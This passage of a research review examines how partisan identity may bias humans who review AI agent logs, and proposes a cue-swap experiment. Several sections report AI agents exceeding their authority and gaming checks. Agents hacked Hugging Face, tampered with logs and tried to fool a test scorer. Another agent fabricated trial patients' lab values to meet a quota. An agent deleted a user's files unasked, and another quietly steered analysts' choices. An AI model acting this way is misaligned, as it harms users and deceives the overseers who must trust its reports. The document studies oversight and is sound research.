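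Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky court records, in which judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. The study covers real decisions rather than a laboratory task, but the defendants may have differed in ways the scores did not capture.

People also seem to treat AI and human decisions similarly when they oversee how money is divided. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) reports that reviewers were no more likely to overrule an AI than a person. If this holds more widely, older research on bias toward human decisions would be a reasonable guide to single AI decisions too.

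### AI findings that support one political side

An AI's decision can also favor one side of a political dispute. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested how people respond to such decisions in three experiments with 804 participants. In each scenario, a reliable AI system detected statistically unusual decisions by a loan manager or a sitting judge. For example, one loan manager had rejected an unusual number of mortgage applications from same-sex couples, and one judge had sided unusually often with people suing companies over pollution.

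Liu and Moore expected the mortgage finding to appeal to liberals and the pollution finding to conservatives. Participants rated whether the person should face an investigation, whether they trusted the AI's judgment and whether the AI was fair.

People were more willing to act on a finding that suited their politics. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, each standard deviation further to the political right lowered willingness to investigate by 0.16 standard deviations in the liberal scenarios and raised it by 0.15 in the conservative ones. The difference between these slopes, 0.31, is the effect of political fit. Fit had no clear effect on trust or perceived fairness in that experiment, but it affected all three ratings in the second. In the third, which measured participants' views on the specific issues, fit again affected willingness to act and perceived fairness.

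The effect was stronger among liberals, although Liu and Moore had predicted the opposite. This may be because their samples included few people who could show a strong conservative bias. About 60% of participants in each experiment were left of center and no more than about 20% were right of center. In the first experiment, even a person one standard deviation to the right of the average was only slightly right of the midpoint of the political scale.

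As with the disputed videos, different prior beliefs could explain part of the effect, because a statistical anomaly could reflect either prejudice or an unusual set of cases. Liu and Moore acknowledge that it can be rational for political fit to affect people's judgments.

The design still resembles an important and increasingly common kind of incident review, in which an automated monitor flags suspicious agent behavior and a person must judge both the monitor and the agent. Based on these results, a reviewer might be more willing to open an investigation when the flagged agent serves a cause they oppose, even if they trust the monitor equally either way.

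### Attitudes to AI as a source of error

Some people dislike or admire AI in general, whoever is using it. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether such attitudes affect how people read simple evidence. They used a question with a correct answer. One version showed how satisfied people were with two ways of handling applications for parking permits:

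| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks had more satisfied applicants in total, but a larger share of the AI's applicants were satisfied, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks had the higher rate. A control group saw the same numbers labeled only "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". In this study and a second one, 1,692 and 2,464 Germans respectively answered similar questions about parking permits, self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

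Attitudes to AI had no effect when the labels were neutral, so people who liked AI were not simply better at arithmetic. With the AI label, attitudes had a large effect. In the parking case, people whose feelings about AI strongly matched the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the control group, and people whose feelings strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. In the reoffending case, a conflict with people's attitudes reduced their accuracy, but a match did not improve it.

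This shows clearly that a label can change how people read the same numbers, but it doesn't show that they were protecting a group. Average accuracy in the parking case was only 52%, when guessing would have given 50%. Many participants probably couldn't work out the answer and chose the one they already thought likely, which they could do without wanting to protect a group.

These attitudes also did not amount to a political identity. Participants' views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly affected their answers only in some cases, most clearly the one about reoffending. Hemesath and Tepe also note that in earlier research, people's place on the left–right scale explained little about how they wanted governments to regulate AI. A log reviewer's feelings about AI may therefore be worth measuring separately from their politics.

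*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to everyday review. The researchers surveyed people in the United States about their attitudes to AI, and a week later invited them to an apparently unrelated job. The 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers controlled these figures and deliberately included wrong ones.

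People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. People skeptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favored automation relied on it too much. Simply rejecting more suggestions could also have helped skeptics catch more errors, but it would have lowered their overall accuracy unless many of the suggestions were wrong.

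Skepticism helps a reviewer most when an AI makes many mistakes, but it doesn't make people better reviewers in general. In Hemesath and Tepe's study, people with negative attitudes were less accurate whenever the AI had performed better. If an AI is nearly always right, a skeptic may become the hasty reviewer in the earlier table.

When Beck and colleagues required people to correct any error they flagged, instead of just flagging it, people accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Dores Cruz and colleagues did find an improvement with bonuses, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. Few people have a political reason to misread a figure in an emissions table, so a bonus there could only increase effort. In a welfare decision, a bonus might also persuade people to set aside a preference about who deserves help.

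### AI systems that seem to take a side

A reviewer may also see the AI itself as a political ally or opponent. Wingen, Altenmüller and Dorrough examined this effect in four studies with 1,752 participants in total, summarized in an abstract in the EASP program. In the first study, 499 Americans trusted AI language models more when they thought the models shared their ideology. That correlation could arise because people assume that any system they trust agrees with them.

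The next two studies addressed this problem experimentally. Wingen and colleagues varied what 493 people were told about a model's ideology, and people trusted the model more when its ideology matched their own. With another 499 people, they varied perceived similarity directly, and greater similarity increased both trust and willingness to rely on the model's recommendations. A smaller study of German students had similar results. These studies don't show whether people would excuse a model's misconduct because it seemed to be on their side.

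A warning about bias can also change how people argue with an AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each held a common misconception about economics, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. They discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. Before the discussion, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources from the other party. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

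Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. It also lowered the share of people who fully reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. A more general warning, about biases that AI companies try to correct, reduced persuasion less, so the direction of the supposed bias mattered.

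The stronger warning may have worked by making people want to defend their side. Those who saw it stayed engaged in the conversations, writing more and arguing back more. Other results fit this explanation less well. The warning had no greater effect on strong partisans or on people who especially distrusted the other party, and the difference between Democrats and Republicans was not statistically significant. People may simply have taken the warning as useful information about the source.

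Either way, most of the persuasive effect remained. If the result carried over to agent logs, a reviewer who distrusts the company behind an agent would question the agent's explanations more but still believe many of them. In the voter-list case, such a reviewer might ask how the agent knew the entries were duplicates, as every reviewer should.

### Confirmation bias without group identity

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) show in *Confirmation Bias* that it doesn't require group loyalty. In their two experiments, people checked an AI's answers, and nothing in the questions linked the AI or its answers to a political side.

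In one experiment, 192 people answered questions that were hard for non-specialists, with help from a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a common remedy for confirmation bias. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

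In the other experiment, participants received a long answer from the model and could look for evidence online. After searching, they became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Structured research advice from the model did not help overall. So letting reviewers investigate further may not correct a mistaken first impression.

Recchia and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for some earlier, more encouraging results. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This works better than relying on either the person or the model alone when each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops working as oversight once the person knows little that the model doesn't.

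Ordinary confirmation bias and bias tied to group identity would produce different results in a cue-swap test. Suppose the voter-list agent's report opens with the claim that the agent removed duplicates. Confirmation bias would lead reviewers to read the rest of the log with that claim in mind, so Democrats and Republicans would both lean toward the agent's account, whichever party the clerk belonged to. Group identity bias would make reviewers accept the account more readily when the clerk was from their own party.

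| Type of bias | Gap between parties | Effect of swapping the clerk's party |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias from the agent's report | Little or none | Little or none |
| Bias tied to group identity | Depends on the clerk's party | Moves the two parties' answers in opposite directions |

The distinction matters because a panel with equal numbers from each party would not correct an error that both parties share. The two biases can also combine if a reviewer's politics shape their first impression and confirmation bias then makes them less likely to revise it as they read the rest of the log.

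### From a single decision to a long log

The closest match to these experiments in agent work is an approval request. If the voter-list agent had asked someone to approve the removal of 1,900 entries before deleting them, that person would have faced much the same choice as a welfare reviewer, with a recommendation, some information about the people affected and the power to say no. If the reviewer knew that most of the entries came from neighborhoods that favored one party, that could have influenced their answer. As with Claude Code's command requests, though, this could happen only if the reviewer read what they were approving.

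Reviewing a finished log is less like making an allocation decision. The school board members in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study had a small table with a score and a short evaluation for each of three teachers. Unlike them, a log reviewer has to work out what happened, whether someone permitted it and what the AI agent was trying to do before reaching a verdict. Group identity could affect some of these judgments more than others, but the welfare experiments can't show which because they recorded only the final decision.

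In the EASP program, Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson report six studies in which people expected AI performance to vary less than human performance. As a result, people revised their impressions of an AI more sharply than those of a person after the same change in performance. One careless command early in a log might therefore lead reviewers to read later, ambiguous commands as careless too. This would affect all reviewers, but an identity cue near the start of the log could make some of them quicker to notice the first mistake.

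The largest difference is that an agent can influence the person's judgment throughout the work. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an AI coding agent to evaluate a policy. Each analyst made four analytical choices and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

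Participants chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half still considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test group identity, and the agent in their study influenced participants so strongly that people's prior views could have made little difference. People might resist more if the agent recommended something that offended their politics. If they didn't, reviewers from both parties could reach the same verdict because the agent had persuaded them, and their written reasons would show little of its influence.

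## Evidence from agent logs and incident reviews

People who label agent logs for researchers usually agree with one another, and more closely than people who rated news comments and chatbot answers. But the labelers come from small panels of similar people, and they have little reason to take political sides when reading the logs. Reviews of real incidents produce more disagreement, mostly among people and organizations with something to gain or lose.

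### How often judges agree

In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled 2,264 steps from the logs of computer-using agents. They marked each step as aligned with the user's request or as misaligned in one of three ways: the agent obeyed malicious text on the screen, caused harm the user did not want, or did something irrelevant. Agreement among the three was very high (kappa = 0.84).

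Much of the material was clear-cut. An experienced annotator had removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty space. Of the 1,000 steps labeled misaligned, 562 showed an agent obeying planted instructions, and the researchers had kept only runs in which the attack succeeded. Harmful steps without an attack were rare, so the researchers inserted some into ordinary runs and checked the results by hand. In one, a user asks for a video's subtitles as a separate file, and the agent saves them and then deletes the video as cleanup. This resembles the voter-list case, except that the user never asked the agent to tidy anything.

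Labelers were also instructed to prefer "aligned" when they were in doubt and an action could plausibly serve the user's goal, and to use "ambiguous" sparingly. A shared default like this raises agreement even when two people interpret a step differently. The remaining disagreements were mainly about how severe the harm was.

For *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers label 216 logs as safe, unsafe or a failed run. The reviewers agreed on 210 of the 216. The researchers chose the logs without regard to an AI evaluator's verdicts on them, and excluded the six disputed logs only when they compared the reviewers with that evaluator. It matched the reviewers on 202 of the remaining 210.

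Both reviewers worked on the project, had backgrounds in AI agents and agent safety, and had a written criterion for each case. For ambiguous requests, the criteria generally count an agent as unsafe if it guesses what the user meant and takes a risky step before asking. Under such a rule, the voter-list log is easy to judge because the agent deleted 1,900 entries without asking. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether "tidy" covered deletions, because whoever wrote the criterion already decided that the agent should have asked.

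In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students at the researchers' own institution read 931 logs and judged whether the agent had completed its task on the phone. Two to four people labeled each log. Pairs agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their differences by discussion. Disagreement on this scale can matter, since the paper reports that an AI judge that gets even 10–15% of logs wrong can substantially change which agents rank highest.

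People agree less when they have to describe an action in detail. Gao and colleagues had human coders label 90 quotations from agent logs using 10 broad categories, such as planning and reasoning, which divide into 46 narrower ones and then 120 very specific ones. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for the broad categories, 0.44 for the narrower ones and 0.27 for the most specific. In the voter-list log, two people could agree that the agent was reasoning when it wrote its note about duplicates, but disagree about whether it was inferring an error or sorting entries into categories.

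Some of that disagreement is probably about the labels rather than the agents. In a separate exercise, two of the researchers coded sentences from research papers and had a kappa of 0.53 for the broad categories. After discussing unclear definitions for about an hour and a half, they coded new sentences and reached 0.87. The two sets had only 15 and 20 sentences, so chance may account for part of the improvement.

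The table compares these results, but two of the kappas are estimates. The estimate for Chen and colleagues assumes that about a third of the logs were safe, roughly the share in the AI evaluator's results for the same three models. The estimate for Wang and colleagues uses their final count of 492 successes and 439 failures.

| Study | What people judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
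| Ning and colleagues | Whether and how a step was misaligned | – | 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether a run was safe | 97% | about 0.94 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a phone task succeeded | 88% | about 0.77 |
| Gao and colleagues | Broad type of action | 86% | 0.81 |
| Gao and colleagues | Narrower type of action | 48% | 0.44 |
| Gao and colleagues | Most specific type of action | 30% | 0.27 |

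These figures suggest that people can agree about logs even when the logs are messy. Two people usually give the same answer when they have a clear question and a written rule.

### What agreement among similar judges leaves out

None of the four papers reports the judges' politics. Chen and colleagues describe their reviewers' professional backgrounds, and Wang and colleagues say their students were proficient in English and experienced with Android phones. The largest panel had nine people, too few for a useful comparison between parties even if the researchers had recorded politics.

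Gao and colleagues' data incidentally show that agreement among similar judges is a poor guide to whether others would agree. Three AI models labeled passages from agent logs using the same categories, and their kappa for the most specific labels was 0.65. Kappa between each model and human labels was only 0.27 to 0.33. Someone who saw only the first figure might have thought the labels were fairly reliable. The comparison is rough, because the passages differed and the models' figure covers only passages that all three had picked out. People also agreed no better with one another than with the models, so the gap isn't evidence that people and models form two opposing camps.

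The same could happen with political groups. A panel of Democrats and a panel of Republicans might each agree almost perfectly among themselves about a set of logs but disagree with each other. Researchers who recruited only one panel would not detect the disagreement.

A politically mixed panel might not reveal the problem either if the researchers reported only one overall figure. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each review the same 100 logs. Ninety have nothing to do with politics, and both reviewers mark the same 27 of those as violations. In the other ten, an agent deletes voters from a contact list. Five deletions hurt Democrats and five hurt Republicans, and each reviewer marks a violation only when the deletion hurts their own party.

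The reviewers disagree about every political log but agree on 90% of all the logs. Each marks 32 of the 100 logs as violations, so chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68² ≈ 0.56, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.77. This is close to the estimate for the phone tasks, where nobody had a political reason to disagree.

Chen and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed on six of 216 logs. If the reviewers had belonged to opposing parties, this would have been evidence that politics did not divide them on these logs. But the logs were synthetic records of tasks such as booking tickets, with few details that would link an agent to a political side. To find an effect of group identity, researchers need judges from different groups and logs that those groups might disagree about.

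### Whether judging an AI weakens the effect

People may care less about whose side an actor is on when the actor is a machine. In *When AI is fairer than humans*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested a related idea in three experiments with 1,880 Americans. Participants evaluated financial decisions by an AI or a person. The researchers randomly assigned them to benefit from the decision, lose by it or be unaffected.

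Self-interest biased participants' judgments in experiments by Miazek and Bocian. In the first two experiments, participants rated a decision-maker as fairer and more moral when an unfair decision benefited them than when it benefited someone else. In the third, they preferred a decision-maker whose unfair decision helped them to one whose fair decision cost them money. The bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI. In the second and third experiments, Miazek and Bocian linked this difference to participants seeing less of a mind in the AI and liking it less.

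But the participants stood to gain or lose personally, and self-interest is different from group identity. A Republican in another state gains nothing when an agent deletes Democrats from a county mailing list, but may still want to defend the Republican clerk who runs the office. The researchers could also create a financial stake within minutes, whereas people often hold party loyalties for decades and share them with friends and family. So even if bias from self-interest weakens, bias from group identity may not.

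Miazek and Bocian's proposed explanation suggests when the result might carry over. If people are less biased about an AI because they see little mind in it, group identity should matter less when they judge the agent's own aim. It could still matter just as much when they judge the people behind the agent. In the voter-list case, these are the staff member, the clerk and the company that built the system.

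In the EASP program, de Mello and Inzlicht report that when people thought about AI wrongdoing in the abstract, their first impulse was to penalize the AI's creators. But people who had just played a game with an AI that wronged them chose to punish the AI by taking away its tokens, even though they knew it would not be aware of this. An incident reviewer who only reads about an agent's actions might therefore assign blame differently from a user who lost files because of them.

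*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, by Dong and Bocian (2024), found that people hold AI morally responsible "for their own but not others' transgressions". A staff member who asked an agent to tidy the list might therefore blame the agent, while a colleague might blame the staff member. This bias comes from self-interest, but a party's supporters might make similar excuses for one of their own officials.

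Dislike of AI could also affect judgments independently of politics. In the same program, Ladak and colleagues developed a scale of moral bias against AI in five studies with 2,129 people. Scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices, so a reviewer's bias against AI agents in general would be hard to guess from their other prejudices.

Other evidence suggests that political bias also affects how people judge AI. Reviewers of AI welfare recommendations made different errors depending on their party, and people trusted a language model more when they believed it shared their ideology. Neither experiment included a human actor for comparison, so they can't show whether identity effects are weaker for AI than for humans.

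### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that people can agree on most of the facts of an incident and still disagree about intent and blame. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". California later sued over the same events, so the company and the state agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in.

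Even an unbiased investigator could reach a wrong conclusion from an altered log or miss something in a short investigation. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research employee who worked on the investigation with METR, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs. According to a copy of the report's opening on the website beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

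Accounts of the agents' motive differed. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said they broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. METR and Redwood Research reached a different conclusion after reading the transcripts. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting their cheats. On this reading, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

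Both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI gave its account weeks before METR and Redwood Research published theirs, so new evidence could explain why they give different motives. About 700 agents took part in the attack and may not all have had the same goal, so any single motive simplifies what happened. The motive matters for prevention because protecting the answers better might help if the agents were trying to get them, but would have done little if the agents were trying to make the scorer accept their cheats.

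Breaking into another company's servers was a violation under either account, so intent matters less for the verdict. The main public dispute is about who is to blame and how serious the failure was. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which left open whether the company should have prevented it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit on November 16 alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. By alleging that OpenAI acted knowingly, Bonta moves the question of intent from the agents to the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards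 and published detailed technical and independent reports.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit also alleges that the company refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of. More documents could settle some of this dispute, but not the question of how much risk a company may reasonably take when testing a powerful system.

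These accounts don't show that partisanship caused the disagreements. California is suing and OpenAI is defending itself, so each has a direct interest in its own version. The investigators had different evidence than the public did, and limited time to study it. All of these positions would make sense even if everyone involved belonged to the same party.

Polls could show whether the public divides along party lines, provided pollsters ask about facts, motives and blame separately, as YouGov did after the Minneapolis shooting. A party gap on blame alone would be hard to interpret, because Republicans and Democrats could agree on everything the agents did and still differ over how strictly the government should regulate technology companies.

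### A cue-swap test for the voter list

A cue-swap test could directly measure how group identity affects log reviews. Each judge would read one of two versions of the voter-list log, which would differ only in whether the clerk in charge of the office is a Democrat or a Republican. The log should not mention which neighborhoods lost entries, because that would add a second political cue and make the result harder to explain.

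Researchers would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and randomly assign the two versions within each party, giving four equal groups. They would ideally ask about party, attitudes to AI and expectations of each party's officials in a separate survey a week earlier, so that the questions don't reveal the purpose of the test. Participants would then answer several questions, because the meaning of an effect would depend on which answer it changed.

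| Question | Does the log settle it? | What it could mean if answers depend on the clerk's party |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ask before deleting entries? | Yes, it did not ask | Some judges are misreporting the log |
| Were the 1,900 entries really duplicates? | No | Judges are filling a gap with their expectations |
| Did "tidy the list" cover deletions? | No | Judges are reading the same request differently |
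| Was the agent trying to influence who got the mailing? | No | Judges may be biased or may treat the clerk's party as evidence |
| Was the deletion a violation? | No | Judges may be applying a double standard |

The judges should be able to reread the log while they answer. Otherwise, they might get the first question wrong because they forgot what the log said. Researchers should wait until the end to ask whether judges noticed the clerk's party, and should keep everyone in the main analysis. If one party's supporters paid more attention to the clerk, dropping people who missed the detail would make the groups no longer comparable.

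The main result would be a difference in differences, as in the protest experiment. Suppose the judges answered the violation question like this:

| Judges | Democratic clerk | Republican clerk | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 47.5% | 52.5% | +5 |
| Republicans | 52.5% | 47.5% | −5 |

The difference in differences is 5 − (−5) = 10 points, but each party's judges are only 5 points more likely to see a violation when the clerk belongs to the other party.

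An effect this small requires a large sample. With one yes-or-no answer per judge and about half of the judges in each cell saying yes, the variance of each cell's percentage is 0.5 × 0.5 / n, where n is the number of judges in the cell. The variances of the four cells add up:

standard error = √(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1 / √n

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To achieve this, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84):

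n = (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

The test therefore needs about 784 judges per cell, or 3,136 in total. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Difference in differences | Judges per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 49 | 196 |
| 20 points | 196 | 784 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |

Fewer than 20 judges per cell would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 66 points in the protest experiment, but a county mailing list is unlikely to provoke people as much as abortion does.

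Even with 3,136 judges, if the true pattern matched the example above, the researchers would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the 5-point change within either party. They might therefore find an overall effect without being able to show that both parties contributed to it. If they found no effect, the margin of error would be about 7 points in either direction, which would rule out a large bias but not a small one.

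Few people should get a question wrong when the log settles it, so a large effect of group identity is unlikely. If about 10% of judges wrongly said that the agent had asked first, 282 judges per cell would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in differences. A more plausible effect might move the two parties' error rates by 2 points each in opposite directions. Detecting that 4-point difference in differences would take 1,764 judges per cell.

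Researchers could also test whether identity matters less for an AI than for a person by adding versions in which a temporary office worker deletes the entries and writes the same notes. This would double the number of cells to eight, and each cell would need 1,568 judges (12,544 in total) to detect a 10-point gap between the effect for the agent and the effect for the worker. A smaller study could still measure the effect for the agent, but it might not show whether the effect for a worker is different.

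One log is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion, however many people read it. The voter list has an obvious connection to party politics that most agent tasks lack. A better study would divide the judges among several logs and assign an identity cue to each.

Some of those logs could be real. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a simulated medical trial. Only 30 qualified. The agent wrote that the other 25 patients' lab results might be "data entry errors" and replaced them with made-up values that met the requirement. As with the voter list, the agent gave an innocent reason for changing the records, though here the log gives readers good grounds to reject it. Four AI models judged the benchmark's runs, and in 96.5%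 of cases at least three agreed on whether there had been an intentional violation. A cue-swap test could show whether people would agree as readily if they knew the politics of the trial's sponsor.

The hardest part may be finding suitable judges. Members of the public are easy to recruit in the thousands, but many would struggle with a raw log and might need a plain-language version, which could change their judgments. Professional reviewers can read the original but are scarce. A company with about 200 of them, divided equally between the parties, could reliably detect only effects of about 40 points or more.

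## Changing what each reviewer sees and is asked

Few organizations have enough reviewers to measure an identity effect of ordinary size, but they can still try to prevent one. They can rely on reviewers whose training makes them resistant to it, or change what reviewers see and are asked. The best evidence on training comes from courts.

### Sitting judges and two ambiguous laws

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave the same two legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. Participants had to decide whether someone had broken an ambiguously worded law.

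The first law banned leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants admitted leaving 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who wanted drinking water while they built a border fence.

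The second law made it a crime for officials to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information from investigations. A police officer had warned a family-planning center that a job applicant belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion dispute. He admitted this but said he hadn't known about the ban, so the verdict depended on whether "knowingly" required him to know about it. In one version the center gave out information on abortion services, and in the other it was a religious center that counseled women on alternatives.

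These identity cues were irrelevant to what either law meant, but they changed the public's verdicts. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% thought the aid workers had broken the law and 41% thought the construction workers had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The difference in differences is (77 − 41) − (52 − 74) = 58 points, or an average of 29 points per group, compared with 33 in the protest experiment.

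Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their worldview. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Group | Water containers | Police officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
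| Sitting judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

This is strong evidence that sitting judges were less biased than the public on these problems, but weaker evidence that they had no bias at all. The results fit no bias about 20 times better than a 10-point bias, but less than 3 times better than a 5-point bias.

Clear majorities of lawyers and sitting judges also found that the officer had broken the law and that the people who left the water had not, whichever version they read. The public split almost evenly in three of the four versions.

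This resistance was limited to legal work. Sitting judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines over the risks of global warming and legal marijuana, much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for a trained ability to see what matters in a familiar type of case. Strong chess players similarly learn from long experience to recognize a good position without calculating every move.

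Other experiments show that irrelevant details can sway sitting judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. A weak precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the original ruling differed by 45 percent between two defendants whose characteristics were legally irrelevant. Only 32 judges took part, so the true difference could be much smaller. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) also conclude in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a wider review of research on courts, that several factors outside the law influence decisions, including how sympathetic a litigant seems.

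These findings are compatible with the 2016 results because Kahan and colleagues measured only differences between worldviews. A detail that makes a defendant sympathetic to everyone would move sitting judges of all political views in the same direction.

### Whether training would protect AI reviewers

Lawyers share years of training and a large stock of decided cases. People who review agent logs have neither, and researchers haven't yet agreed on terms for what agents do. An experienced programmer may be good at finding bugs but have little practice in deciding what a request to "tidy" a list permits. Law students may therefore be a better comparison for these reviewers than sitting judges. The best estimate of the students' bias is about half the public's, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no bias.

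The task also differed from watching a recording or reading a log. The defendants admitted what they had done, so participants only had to apply an ambiguous statute to agreed facts. The study doesn't show whether sitting judges would have agreed about who was blocking a door in the protest video. It is most relevant to the voter-list question of whether "tidy" covered deletions.

Training may help less when the rule requires a value judgment. Kahan and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci in which sitting judges' politics predicted whether they considered the death penalty constitutional, but not whether they admitted evidence about whether it deters crime. Some grading rules for agent logs ask whether an action would surprise or annoy a reasonable user, which leaves similar room for a reviewer's own values.

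People might not believe that reviewers are unbiased, even when they are. When people divide along cultural lines over a case, they tend to see any ruling on it as partisan, and Kahan and colleagues argue that courts have no reliable way to show the public that a decision was neutral. A company reviewing its own agent would probably find it harder than a court does to show neutrality.

### Hiding identity cues

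A detail can't influence reviewers who never learn it. In the voter-list case, an organization could replace the names of the clerk, the party and the company that built the agent with neutral labels.

*Reducing discrimination* (Axt and Lai) tested this approach and others in eight studies with 7,921 participants in total. It distinguishes noise, the total number of errors, from bias, the degree to which errors favor one group. Suppose reviewers misjudge 16 logs, with 12 errors favoring Democratic officials and 4 favoring Republican ones. A remedy that halves the errors in each direction reduces noise and narrows the gap from 8 errors to 4, but three quarters of the remaining errors still favor Democrats. A remedy that leaves 16 errors, split evenly between the parties, removes the bias without reducing the noise.

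Removing demographic information eliminated bias in these studies. That outcome is almost guaranteed if the information is really gone, so it is little evidence of how well hiding cues would work on a log full of indirect clues to identity. The accuracy bonuses and clearer instructions that helped some welfare reviewers could reduce noise without reducing bias.

Identity cues can change how people read a text. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017), Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten coders each classify 200 statements on immigration from party manifestos, with party labels assigned at random or left out. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration when it was labeled as coming from the Greens. A populist radical-right label also changed their answers, but mainstream parties' labels had no effect. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera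 and Driggers, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models and found that they used party cues too. There would therefore still be reason to hide identity cues if an AI model replaced the human reviewers.

In other studies there was little bias to remove. Van der Velden and colleagues predicted that hiding a party's name would reduce the effect of annotators' ideology on how they read political sentences. Hiding the name did not reduce this effect in either the Netherlands or the United States, but ideology had barely affected their readings to begin with.

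Cues may also matter less in a long document than in a single sentence. *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?* describes an experiment in which 8,000 Americans read versions of 80 Associated Press articles with the party cues left in or masked. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of research by Skytte published in 2025, reports that most people barely changed their policy views in response to such cues. Policy views differ from perceived facts, but an agent log with hundreds of steps could similarly weaken the effect of a clerk's party.

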